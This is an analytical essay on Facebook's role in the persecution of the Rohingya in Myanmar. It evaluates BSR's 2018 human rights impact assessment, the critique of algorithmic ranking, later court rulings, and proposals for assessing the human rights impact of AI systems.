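# Lessons for AI governance from Facebook's Myanmar human rights impact assessment

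## What happened on Facebook in Myanmar, and what did the 2018 assessment conclude?

A human rights impact assessment examines how an organisation's product, policy or operation affects people's internationally recognised rights. Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, asked whether such assessments could help govern artificial intelligence. They examined BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study of Facebook in Myanmar, because they thought it showed the usual method failing on a product that runs on an algorithm. Facebook, the company now called Meta, had commissioned the study from BSR, a non-profit organisation that works with more than 250 member companies.

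### A country that came online through Facebook

Myanmar came under military rule in 1962. A nominally civilian government took over after an election in 2010, and Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won an openly contested election in 2015. But the army kept much of its power. Its commander-in-chief appointed the ministers for defence, border affairs and home affairs, and a quarter of the members of every legislature.

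For decades the state had also controlled communications. In 2009 fewer than 1% of people had a smartphone or internet at home, according to BSR. The country began to open up in 2011 and then liberalised its telecoms market. Facebook spread very fast from 2013. Latonero and Agarwal put mobile access at 56% by 2015. In January 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users, 29% more than a year earlier, in a population of some 53 million.

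Those 20 million were roughly everyone in Myanmar who was online. Most new phones came with Facebook already installed, and shop owners often set up the buyer's account, sometimes without telling the buyer the password. Government departments ran Facebook pages even where they had no website. People got their news on Facebook, and BSR found that many of them had trouble telling real reports from rumours. More than 90% of phones used Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese script that does not follow the international Unicode standard, which made it harder for users to report harmful posts and for the company to deal with them. Facebook had no office or staff in the country.

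Local organisations first complained to Facebook about the danger in 2012, according to BSR. Latonero and Agarwal report that civil society leaders travelled several times to the company's California headquarters between 2015 and 2017 to explain how people were using the platform to stir up violence, and compared this use to the radio broadcasts that had incited killing in the Rwandan genocide. The founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, said afterwards, "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly." In April 2018 a group of organisations wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about messages that had spread across the whole country and led to at least three violent incidents. One of BSR's interviewees said Facebook took real action only after that letter attracted attention, following four years of appeals.

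### The expulsion of the Rohingya and the UN's findings

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority who lived mainly in Rakhine State. Since independence in 1948, successive governments have refused to recognise them as one of the country's ethnic groups and have denied them citizenship, leaving most of them stateless. The authorities also restricted where they could travel, whom they could marry and what work they could do. In 2016 and 2017 the army carried out what it called "clearance operations" in Rakhine, in which soldiers killed and raped people and burned villages. More than 650,000 people fled, according to Latonero and Agarwal.

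Hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years before that. Prominent Buddhist monks, officers and officials took part in the campaign. At one point the government posted photographs of dead babies and dismembered children and claimed that Rohingya had attacked them, a claim later debunked.

The UN Human Rights Council had set up an Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which reported in August 2018 and published more than 400 pages of detailed findings in September. Latonero and Agarwal write that the Mission found that Myanmar's government had committed genocide. BSR summarised the conclusion more narrowly, saying that there had been serious crimes under international law that warranted criminal investigation and prosecution. BSR's summary is safer, because the Mission was not a court and left guilt for judges to decide. Latonero and Agarwal themselves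 report that it recommended that the military face prosecution for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

The Mission cited a wide range of Facebook posts by officials and community leaders. According to Latonero and Agarwal, it concluded that the authorities' use of Facebook had helped hate speech flourish and could make people more willing to answer calls for violence. The Mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent investigation of that question. It also recommended that Facebook and other platforms carry out in-depth human rights impact assessments before entering any new market, especially one with ethnic or religious tensions.

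That same month, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages and banned 20 people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, and the army's television network. It acted partly because of what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Pages that looked like independent news or opinion had been covertly pushing the military's messages.

### The 2026 judgment

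On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague, found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya of northern Rakhine. The Gambia had brought the case under the Genocide Convention. *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reported that the Court had never before found a state responsible for genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to the judgment, the Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead, found that more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh, and counted about 392 villages that the operations had wholly or partly destroyed.

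The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations but disagreed about intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the army's actions. The majority ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely, make reparation and investigate the suspects. The Court has no power to enforce this order, as PBS News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya* (2026) pointed out.

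The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) discusses Facebook as part of the evidence about the army. Paragraphs 161 to 168 describe a "Facebook military network" in the Court's account of hate speech, which is part of its review of how Myanmar had historically treated the Rohingya. The name suggests the sort of covert operation that Facebook had described in August 2018. Staschen (2026), in a post on the social network Mastodon, quoted one sentence from the ruling: "Myanmar's military broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya through the Facebook military network." He counted 37 mentions of Facebook and took them as proof of how central the company's role had been. However, the sentence he quoted is a finding about what the military did with Facebook, and does not address what Facebook's own systems did with the military's posts.

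The judges returned to anti-Rohingya hate speech in paragraphs 402 to 404, as one of the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent. They also held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. So the hate speech seems to have counted mainly as context and evidence of intent, and much less as a breach in its own right. Meta could not have been a party to the case, because only states can be parties before this court, as *ICJ*, from the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), explains. The ruling makes it much harder to dispute what happened in Rakhine, but it does not decide whether the company is liable.

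### The standard for companies

BSR applied a softer standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law. Human rights treaties bind states, and for a long time it was unclear what, if anything, they required of companies. The Guiding Principles, which the UN's special representative John Ruggie drew up and published in 2011, are the usual answer. They give states a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for victims to have access to a remedy.

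To meet its responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing its actual and possible effects on people's rights, acting on what it finds, tracking whether the action works, and reporting publicly. The process should be continuous because the risks change as the business and the country change. An impact assessment covers the first step, for which the Principles do not prescribe a method.

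They do, however, distinguish three ways a company can be connected to a harm. A clothing company, for example, has *caused* a harm if it locks the fire doors of its own factory and workers die in a fire. It has *contributed* to a harm if it suddenly halves a supplier's delivery time, knowing the supplier can meet the deadline only by forcing staff to work through the night. And a harm is *directly linked* to the company's products if a supplier breaks its contract by passing the sewing on to a workshop that employs children, even though the company neither did this nor pushed anyone into it.

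Each connection calls for a different response. A company that causes a harm should stop it. One that contributes to a harm should stop contributing, then use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what others do wrong, to reduce whatever harm remains. A company with only a direct link has more room for judgement. It weighs its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how much it depends on the relationship, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. An assessor's choice between "contributed" and "linked" also affects whether the company should provide remedy. Under Principle 22, as BSR quotes it, companies that have caused or contributed to harm should provide for remediation or cooperate in it, whereas a company with only a direct link does not have to provide it, though it may take a role.

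### How BSR worked

BSR carried out the assessment between May and September 2018. Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned it after UN investigators had found genocide, but by BSR's dates the work began about three months before the investigators published their report.

BSR's staff first read up on Myanmar and on Facebook's policies and interviewed Facebook employees. They then identified the rights at stake, starting from the main human rights treaties, ranked them, and wrote recommendations. They visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in dialogues that Facebook had organised and once independently, and consulted around 60 people. BSR calls these people "potentially affected rightsholders and stakeholders". Rightsholders are people whose rights may be affected. The group included human rights defenders and digital rights activists, but also trade organisations, government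 representatives and foreign companies investing in the country. BSR kept all the names confidential for safety, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 60 were at risk, or whether any were Rohingya.

Facebook paid for the assessment and had the right to review and comment on the draft, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR said openly that the assessment was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission about human rights violations in Myanmar. It had not examined all of the company's data and records, and judging how well Facebook carried out its own policies was outside the scope. BSR wrote that the priorities and recommendations "are focused on the future, rather than the past", and it considered past harm mainly as a guide to what was likely to happen again. That is a defensible choice for an action plan, but it means the document is not a full account of what Facebook had done in 2016 and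 2017.

### Six factors and a verdict on hate speech

BSR identified seven priority areas: security, privacy, freedom of expression (together with assembly and association), children's rights, nondiscrimination, standard of living, and access to culture. In each, it listed specific risks or opportunities and judged them by six factors. The entry most relevant to what had happened to the Rohingya, listed first under security, is the risk that hate speech, including coordinated content meant to promote violence, "may be posted on the Facebook platform, but not discovered and removed".

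| Factor | What it asks | BSR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many people could the harm affect? | Only some of the 20 million users, especially women, minorities, human rights defenders and political activists, but still a large number |
| Scale | How serious is it for the victim? | Severe, because incitement puts lives and bodily safety at risk |
| Remediability | Can a remedy put the victim back where they were? | Not reliably: Facebook can take a post down, but violence may already have followed, and others can post it again |
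| Likelihood | How likely is it in the next five years? | High: it had happened before and was happening still, and the 2020 elections and the ban on army officials added to the risk |
| Attribution | How closely is Facebook connected to it? | Directly linked, through users who break its rules; Facebook does not cause or contribute to it |
| Leverage | How much can Facebook change? | Some, through human and automated moderation and support for digital literacy, though Myanmar's history, politics and conflicts limit it considerably |

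The first three factors measure severity, which sets the order of priority. The other three inform what the company should do. BSR gave its judgements in words, without scores or weights. It gave a single set of judgements for all seven risks in the security table, which range from hate speech and harassment to stolen user data, so there is no separate reasoning about hate speech.

BSR's argument for attributing the harm to users was short. It observed that internet companies will often be linked to hate speech, hacking or child abuse material on their platforms without causing or contributing to any of it. In Myanmar, BSR reasoned, users had broken Facebook's Community Standards, the rules on what people may post, so the harm was their doing. BSR did find that Facebook contributes to a violation of free expression when it removes a legitimate post by mistake, because the removal is the company's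 own act. BSR's test was therefore who had acted. Because it had described the risk as a failure to find and delete posts, Facebook's own part was limited to how well it moderated. Latonero and Agarwal later asked whether Facebook also acts when its software chooses which posts to show people.

BSR credited Facebook with a large increase in free expression and noted that activists still relied on it to organise peaceful protests. It warned that overestimating the company's link to the violations could draw attention away from the government and the army. One interviewee told the team that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." But BSR also found that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, that posts were linked to offline violence even if nobody fully understood the relationship, and that fear of attack was driving activists and minorities to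 censor themselves. Most of the people it consulted thought the Community Standards were broadly adequate but complained about their enforcement.

### What BSR recommended

At the company level, BSR therefore asked Facebook to adopt a stand-alone human rights policy, which it did not have, to make senior people accountable for it, to report regularly to the public, and to carry out similar assessments in other high-risk countries. BSR called implementing its advice "far more important than the assessment itself".

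The assessment's advice on Myanmar put enforcement first. It said Facebook should build a team that understood the country's languages and conflicts. Facebook should eventually base a few of the team's members there, but not soon, because the ban on the generals had made retaliation more likely. The company should also act sooner against misinformation that might lead to violence, fund the local groups that had been reporting dangerous posts without pay, and look into preserving deleted material as evidence for later investigations. Finally, it should narrow its definition of a terrorist organisation so that moderators would not silence officially recognised ethnic armed groups.

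BSR also wanted Facebook to keep investing in automated detection. Facebook had reported that its systems found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. That is real progress, but the figure covers only posts that Facebook took down, so it doesn't show how much hate speech stayed up. Local people doubted that the software could handle Burmese at all.

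BSR recommended that Facebook publish enforcement figures specifically for Myanmar and hold a public briefing once or twice a year, following the example of the telecoms company Telenor. It also urged Facebook to give evidence to any international body that might investigate the crimes. It recommended that Facebook help victims learn about remedies from elsewhere if these became available, but not that Facebook provide a remedy itself. This is consistent with BSR's finding of only a direct link.

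The remaining, longer-term recommendations were to lobby for better laws, teach digital literacy, support fact-checkers and "counter hate speech" content, complete the move to Unicode, and plan for the 2020 elections and a possible shift to WhatsApp, where encryption would make moderation harder. BSR also suggested bringing Facebook's online marketplace and digital payments to Myanmar to raise living standards. These suggestions appear in the same set of tables as incitement to violence because BSR had set out to list opportunities as well as risks.

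In one proposal, BSR advised Facebook to research the "distribution characteristics" of hate speech in Myanmar, which concern how it spread rather than how Facebook removed it, and to act on the findings. Local stakeholders had been very interested in this. They wanted Facebook to use its own data to map the networks through which hatred and false stories spread, and to share the results with those trying to counter them. BSR's entry for the proposal consists of one sentence of explanation and a quotation about leverage from the Guiding Principles.

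## What did the 2021 paper say the assessment missed, and was it right?

Latonero and Agarwal accepted that BSR had followed a standard method, consulted people in Myanmar and published the full assessment. But they argued that the assessment had failed in two critical ways. BSR had not discussed how people's rights were affected by News Feed ranking, the algorithm that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. It also had not considered how the persecution of the Rohingya was relevant to decisions to launch and run products like News Feed in the country.

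Their worry about ranking starts from how Facebook makes money. Its software uses data the company collects on each user's behaviour to predict which posts will hold that person's attention and draw likes, comments and shares. It places those posts higher, which keeps people on the site and supports the advertising business. Alarming falsehoods can also draw this kind of attention. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling on a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, the judges explained this theory with two imaginary posts, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. The false story draws more angry comments, so more people see it and comment in turn, and its writer learns to post another. If Facebook worked this way in Myanmar, it was helping to spread such posts as well as failing to delete them.

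### What BSR wrote about ranking

BSR knew about the algorithm, since its introduction to Facebook's products described News Feed as "algorithmically ranked" and individual to each person. BSR also noted that Facebook made misinformation less prominent in News Feed rather than removing it, which only makes sense if a post's position affects how much harm it can do. But BSR did not ask what had made such posts prominent.

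The assessment's recommendations (section 7) do not close this gap. They treat News Feed mainly as a place to apply remedies. BSR suggested adding labels with information about news sources, linking to more credible alternatives, and promoting posts that bridge different communities, to "break the echo chamber". It also proposed research into the "distribution characteristics" of hate speech, which sounds closer to what Latonero and Agarwal wanted, but the purpose was to map who passes hatred to whom. Researchers could have studied ranking as part of that work, but BSR did not ask them to. It never recommended testing whether optimising for engagement gave anti-Rohingya posts extra reach, or changing what News Feed optimised for. BSR did suggest a change to the design of WhatsApp, which relatively few people in Myanmar used: limiting how many times users could forward a message.

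BSR also assigned credit and blame inconsistently. Under access to culture, it listed the opportunity to "boost" content that encourages dialogue, and wrote that Facebook "will have contributed to the positive impact" by developing new products or supporting counter speech and reliable news. In the security table, BSR never considered whether Facebook contributes to a negative impact when its software boosts a hateful post.

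So the criticism holds, even if BSR mentioned the algorithm more often than Latonero and Agarwal suggest. The legal scholar Douek (2018) had already made the same point in *Facebook's Role in Myanmar*, published on the site Lawfare two days after Facebook released the assessment. She noted that Adam Mosseri, who had run the News Feed team, had already acknowledged that incentives around click-bait and sensational headlines could help spread hatred and propaganda.

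### What BSR wrote about the Rohingya

The complaint about history is partly wrong. Latonero and Agarwal wrote that BSR did not mention the decades of systematic violations against the Rohingya at all. But BSR did name the Rohingya as a minority whom the state denied citizenship, in a discussion of a law on religious conversion, and it cited the UN Mission on anti-Rohingya sentiment. It also analysed four "race and religion" laws that a Buddhist nationalist organisation had proposed and parliament had approved. One allows local authorities to organise a 36-month gap between a woman's births. Critics feared that officials would aim it at Muslims, and that it could justify an old Rakhine regulation limiting Muslim couples to two children. BSR warned that these laws, together with rumours and hate speech on Facebook, created "an enabling environment" for further abuse. Latonero and Agarwal give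 BSR no credit for analysing the platform and its setting together.

Still, apart from a clause about citizenship, the assessment leaves out the history of the Rohingya, including the forced labour, the land seizures, and the process that required them to register as foreigners. BSR said it would not repeat the "thorough assessments" in public reports, and referred readers to Human Rights Watch, Freedom House, the UN and the US State Department. Even its breakdown of Myanmar's population by ethnic group does not list the Rohingya. Latonero and Agarwal are right that the table on nondiscrimination never names them; it refers to ethnic minorities in general, alongside women, children and political activists.

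The omission matters because, under the Guiding Principles, companies should deal with the most severe impacts first. Latonero and Agarwal concluded that any assessment in Myanmar should begin with the treatment of the Rohingya. This seems right, because a false rumour about a group is more dangerous when the state refuses to protect that group, and even more so when the army is one of the rumour's sources. BSR had the material to say this, but it made a single set of judgements for all security risks, so it could not make this distinction.

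### Did BSR shift the blame?

Latonero and Agarwal inferred from these gaps that BSR had relied too heavily on Myanmar's society and politics to explain why people misused Facebook. They thought this shifted responsibility to others, including users who broke the Community Standards, and away from Facebook, which they believed had a duty to adapt its products from the moment it decided to operate there.

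There is some support for this in the assessment. BSR wrote that the platform and its rules relied on assumptions, such as free speech and the rule of law, that did not hold in Myanmar. It quoted an interviewee who said, "Maybe Myanmar isn't ready for Facebook yet," though the lack of readiness could as easily be described as Facebook's. But BSR still expected the company to act. It addressed its recommendations, 29 by Douek's count, to Facebook and advised the company not to become "too defensive" about its record. BSR did shift responsibility for the harm away from Facebook, which mainly affects whether the company owes anyone a remedy.

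Latonero and Agarwal also overstated what BSR had concluded. They wrote that it found Facebook did not cause or contribute to any human rights harm in Myanmar, but BSR had said that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression by wrongly removing posts. The attributions in BSR's tables concern risks in the years ahead, so they were not a formal finding about 2016 and 2017.

Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a review on an international law blog, identified a different problem in November 2018. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should "identify and assess" its actual and potential adverse impacts, but BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. The reviewer suspected that this change mattered, and BSR's method supports that suspicion. BSR defined actual impacts as those that had already occurred, but listed them only as broad categories such as privacy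 or nondiscrimination. Its detailed entries are all about what might happen next. The reviewer was wrong, though, to claim that BSR made no attempt to address harms "directly linked" to Facebook, since BSR used that category repeatedly.

BSR defended its approach on practical grounds. It wanted an action plan before the 2020 elections, which it expected to bring more incitement, and it wanted to keep attention on the state, which has the legal duty to protect people. Opinio Juris correctly replied that a state's primary responsibility does not absolve a corporation of its own. Douek viewed the forward-looking advice more favorably. She expected it to disappoint people who wanted a reckoning, but thought it meant Facebook could not claim next time that the risks were unforeseeable.

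John Ruggie, who drew up the Guiding Principles, made an argument that is harder for BSR to answer. In a November 2018 piece, which Latonero and Agarwal quote, he asked when a company like Facebook starts "contributing to" harm. He accepted that a company might unwittingly get even very serious cases wrong once or twice. But if it showed a "persistent refusal to substantially change" while others kept using its platform to promote violence, he thought the "contributing to" label became "inescapable".

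On this view, a company's connection to a harm can change over time even if its product stays the same. BSR asked who had posted the content, while Ruggie also asked what the company knew and how long it carried on regardless. His test requires the company to have played some role in the harm, but not proof that an algorithm caused a particular attack.

BSR recorded many of the facts the test needs, including warnings from local groups going back to 2012, but did not use them when it decided on attribution. Latonero and Agarwal's 2021 paper understates how much information was available to BSR because it dates the open letter to Mark Zuckerberg to April 2019, after BSR had finished its work. The paper's own footnote gives the correct date, 5 April 2018, which was before BSR started.

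"Refusal" is a fair description of the years up to 2017, or close to it, but it fits 2018 less well. That July, Facebook began deleting misinformation that could contribute to violence, and by August it had 60 Myanmar language experts reviewing posts, with at least 100 expected by December. That was not many for 20 million users, but it was a change. BSR could have argued that these steps kept Facebook in the "directly linked" category from then on, but it would still have had to explain why the previous five years of warnings made no difference.

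### Did ranking spread the hatred?

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) made the fullest case that Meta had contributed to the abuses against the Rohingya. Amnesty's researchers interviewed Rohingya refugees and used the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. Amnesty concluded that Meta owed the Rohingya a remedy because of its contribution.

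Several of the internal documents concern amplification. In 2016, company researchers studying extremism concluded that Facebook's own recommendation systems made the problem grow. In 2019, staff wrote that they had compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform. A 2020 document concerns a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk in Myanmar whom Facebook had already acted against by the time BSR reported. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests a video to people who have been watching a different one.

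This is strong evidence that Facebook's systems amplified hateful material and that its staff knew, but it is weaker evidence about News Feed in Rakhine in 2017. The 2016 research was not about Myanmar, the 2019 document describes the platform in general, and the Wirathu figure measures video suggestions three years after the mass expulsion. None of them shows how many people saw a given anti-Rohingya post only because of ranking.

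BSR's account of how people in Myanmar used Facebook gives some reason to doubt the picture of a single post collecting reactions until the algorithm carries it across the country. Most users shared a post by copying its text into a new one instead of using the "share" button, so each copy started with no reactions. News Feed still ranked each copy for the friends of whoever pasted it. Users also spread rumours in secret groups and on Messenger, and many ran between two and six accounts. News Feed ranking does not decide who receives a private message, and the messages behind the open letter of April 2018 had spread through Messenger.

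The army's covert pages are another possible explanation. An army with enough pages, followers and fake accounts could reach a large audience under almost any ranking system. But organised accounts can like and comment on one another's posts, which engagement-based ranking rewards, so the propaganda and the algorithm could easily have reinforced each other. Facebook was in the best position to measure how much each mattered, because it held the data on who saw what and why.

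### Did the extra reach lead to violence?

The evidence here is much thinner. Amnesty relied on refugees' testimony and the UN Mission's findings. In a passage that Douek quotes, the Mission said it had "no doubt" that hate speech "significantly contributed to increased tension" and to a climate in which people might become more receptive to incitement. This finding concerns hate speech as a whole and its effect on the climate, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking or link particular posts to particular killings.

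Soldiers also had reasons to kill that did not depend on News Feed. Latonero and Agarwal cite one soldier's testimony that his forces had orders to kill everyone they saw, including children. Posts on Facebook could plausibly have drawn civilians into the attacks or made the wider public readier to accept them. But nobody has established what would have happened with a different feed, so nobody can show how much difference ranking made.

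An assessor could question the label "directly linked" without settling this. Latonero and Agarwal point out that where causation is too hard to establish, an assessment can still find that a product contributed to a harm. Incitement is itself a harm. BSR's own section on security begins with article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which the law should prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Incitement therefore threatens the rights of the people it targets even before anyone acts on it. Judging by the internal documents, ranking probably gave incitement a larger audience, and if it did, it contributed to that harm. Whether ranking also contributed to the killings remains unproven.

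### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Two Rohingya women raised these questions in an American court, in a proposed class action seeking at least $150 billion. They alleged that Facebook's design was defective because it rewarded extreme posts with likes and comments, amplified those posts, and gave users no way to report them in Burmese. A district judge dismissed the suit because the women had filed it too late.

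On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. The court had held in earlier cases that matching users with content counts as publishing, even when an algorithm does it and the user did not ask for the content. The judges considered themselves bound by those cases, so they rejected the claims about ranking.

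They also held that Facebook had made no "material contribution" to the posts, meaning that it had not helped create what made them unlawful. They did not decide whether Facebook had helped cause violence, so the holding does not amount to agreement with BSR. The case had not got past Meta's motion to dismiss, so the judges took the facts from the complaint, and neither side had to prove how News Feed worked or what it did in Rakhine.

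Two judges disagreed about how Facebook's algorithm worked, which shows how little information they had. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one describing a primitive algorithm from 2009 that did not tailor posts to users. Judge Marsha Berzon answered that the complaint also alleged recommendations based on users' interests. BSR, which had interviewed Facebook staff, had described the 2018 News Feed as individualised for each person.

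The plaintiffs had argued that Myanmar's law should govern immunity. BSR had read the country's telecommunications law as making platforms liable for hate speech they abet. The judges found that that law did not address social media companies as publishers, and that no court in Myanmar appeared to have ever decided such a case.

All three judges thought their court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have ruled that Section 230 didn't block the claims if precedent had allowed it, because she regards a recommendation as the company's own message. Nelson preferred to wait for a case about a more modern algorithm. He expected these product liability claims to fail anyway, because he doubted that Facebook is legally a "product".

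In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a new hearing before 11 of the circuit's judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request, as Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported. No court would weigh evidence about what ranking did unless the plaintiffs defeated the immunity defence and also overcame the district judge's finding that they sued too late.

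## How did the paper say AI systems should be assessed, and would its proposals work?

Latonero and Agarwal wanted companies to keep using human rights impact assessments, but with a better method. Assessors had developed the existing one in industries such as clothing and mining, and it gave them few ways to examine software. Latonero and Agarwal also worried that a weak assessment could do harm if a company used it for "ethics washing", publishing it as proof of good behaviour while leaving the product unchanged. When Facebook released BSR's assessment, it announced more Burmese-speaking reviewers and a change to its moderation policy, but no re-examination of its algorithms or business model.

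### Before launch and after it

Latonero and Agarwal would start with a baseline assessment, a record of the human rights situation in a country before a product arrives there. It could identify a "hot spot", a place or event where people's rights are at urgent risk, such as a fragile new democracy or an election. The company could then change the product or stay out. The company also needs a baseline to measure later what the product changed. The assessment requires indicators that the company can track for years and local people who know which groups are vulnerable. Latonero and Agarwal called choosing the indicators "no small task" and did not list any. In Myanmar, one indicator could have been the share of Burmese-language posts that called for violence against Muslims.

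Latonero and Agarwal thought it was not enough to assess a product only before deployment (*ex-ante*) or only afterwards (*ex-post*). Nobody can foresee everything people will do with a system before it launches, and the two conceded that a baseline "cannot definitively predict" its social impact. After launch, an assessor can establish what happened and help victims claim a remedy, but the harm has already occurred, and the product may be so embedded in business and daily life that the company can no longer easily withdraw it.

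The paper classed the Myanmar assessment as a one-time ex-post exercise. That label fits its timing, since it came too late to prevent the expulsions of 2017. But BSR's detailed entries were forecasts for the next five years, so the assessment did not supply the record of past harm that a claim for remedy would need.

The paper proposed repeating the assessment throughout the system's life, because developers update models, and the data and the country change. BSR had also told Facebook to review its findings whenever the local situation or the company's products changed materially. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) sets out a similar cycle for organisations that use AI. They would track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, update the assessment after a material change in the model, provider or context, and give regulators and affected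 communities enough information to test whether the safeguards work.

A full study after every change is unrealistic, though. BSR's took about five months, and a company can change its ranking many times in that period. It would make more sense to run automated measurements continuously and send interviewers back when the numbers jump, an election approaches or the army begins an operation.

### Studying the product and the society together

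Latonero and Agarwal wanted assessors to treat AI as a *sociotechnical system*, which means studying the technology together with the people, institutions and business decisions that shape its effects. A ranking rule that promotes celebrity gossip in one country may promote incitement in another, so assessors would miss the danger if they examined only the software or only the country.

This kind of study needs a team of computer scientists, social scientists, human rights specialists and local organisations. An assessor who doesn't understand ranking cannot judge whether it contributed to a harm or recommend changes to it. They tend instead to make recommendations about what they do understand, such as moderation and digital literacy, which is roughly what happened in 2018.

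The team would also need records. Latonero and Agarwal wanted companies to make developers "show their work" by documenting their choices, so that internal auditors could check those choices against human rights standards. Auditors might learn, for example, that the training data included people's religion or ethnicity. For News Feed, the most useful records would probably have been those showing how much weight each kind of reaction carried and what staff found when they tested a change.

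But documents mainly show what developers intended. Morosini, Cen and colleagues made this point about the social network X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). X has published the source code of its recommendation system, but outsiders cannot verify that code without the model's weights and live data, and the patterns that matter often emerge only when the system runs.

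### Rewriting the hate speech risk

The table below shows the main entry in BSR's security section, the risk that hate speech "may be posted" and not removed, rewritten as a risk about ranking.

| | Original entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Users post hate speech, and Facebook fails to find and remove it | Facebook's ranking spreads hate speech to more people before anyone removes it |
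| Attribution | Directly linked, through users who break the rules | Contributed, if ranking enlarged the audience |
| Leverage | Some, but Myanmar's history, politics and conflicts limit it | Direct control over ranking, and limited leverage over the people who post |
| Data needed | Which posts Facebook removed, who found them and how quickly | Views of each post, where they came from, and how many there would have been under a different ranking |
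| Remedies | Take the post down, and tell victims about remedies available elsewhere | Change the ranking, correct false stories for the people who saw them, and provide or cooperate in remedy for the people targeted |

The attribution changes because BSR's test for wrongly removed posts was whether Facebook itself had acted, and Facebook also acts when it places a post at the top of someone's feed. But this applies only if ranking enlarged the post's audience. Ranking can also shrink an audience, as it was supposed to when Facebook demoted misinformation.

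Facebook can change its own software without leverage over anyone else. It could have stopped treating angry comments as a reason to promote a post, or held back fast-spreading posts until a Burmese speaker had read them. Holding posts back would also have delayed real news, including warnings of an attack, so an assessor would have to weigh that measure against free expression.

Taking a post down does not undo the views it has already had, so remedies need to address the specific harm. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a proposal for semi-automated rights assessments, has the assessor sort each impact into a category that points to a remedial measure. For example, if a passport-control system doesn't work for a traveller, who is then refused a human officer, the traveller has had a right limited. The limitation may become a violation if nobody resolves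 the problem. In Myanmar, a person slandered by a false rumour would need a correction that reached the same readers, while a family driven from its village would need far more than a correction.

The data would change most. In the next table, 13% and 52% are the shares of removed hate speech that Facebook reported finding on its own. All the other numbers are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical figures | Late 2017 | Mid-2018, if posts spread slowly | Mid-2018, if posts spread fast |
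|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found by Facebook itself | 130 | 520 | 520 |
| Facebook's share | 13% | 52% | 52% |
| Average views before removal | 500 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total views | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The figure could have risen to 52% whether views of hate speech fell tenfold or grew tenfold. If another 2,000 hateful posts had stayed up and drawn 1,000 views each, people would have seen hate speech two million more times, and the figure would still be 52%.

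BSR did ask Facebook to publish figures for Myanmar on "prevalence", which in Facebook's usage is the share of all views that go to posts breaking a rule. That would have been much better, but it wouldn't have isolated the effect of ranking. To do that, Facebook could have given a random group of users a chronological feed and compared what they saw with what other users saw. Suppose the ranked feed produced five million views of hateful posts, and the comparison suggested that a chronological feed would have produced two million. Ranking would then account for the other three million. That estimate might still be too low, because people in Myanmar usually shared posts by copying the text, so posts that ranking had made popular would also appear in the chronological feeds. Assigning feeds by town instead of by user would reduce this problem.

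### Would a baseline have stopped Facebook?

Facebook had years of warnings from local groups, so one more document might not have helped. The risks were known even before Facebook became popular in Myanmar. In 2012, the consultancy Deloitte called the potential of the country's telecoms market "immense" but warned of civil unrest and corruption.

Latonero and Agarwal thought the baseline and the warnings would reinforce each other. If a company had entered a place it had already identified as a hot spot, later reports confirming the danger would be enough reason to pause and change course. They also wrote that none of this works unless the company's leaders are committed to acting on the findings, which is a lot to assume given what happened in Myanmar.

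A baseline could have made a difference if Facebook had attached conditions to it in advance. The company might have decided, for example, not to rank Burmese posts by engagement until it had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for every 50,000 users. In August 2018 it had 60 reviewers for about 20 million users, or one for every 333,000, far short of that hypothetical target. Missing a written target is harder to explain away than ignoring a visitor's warning. It would also have strengthened John Ruggie's case for a finding of contribution by establishing a date from which Facebook plainly knew of the problem.

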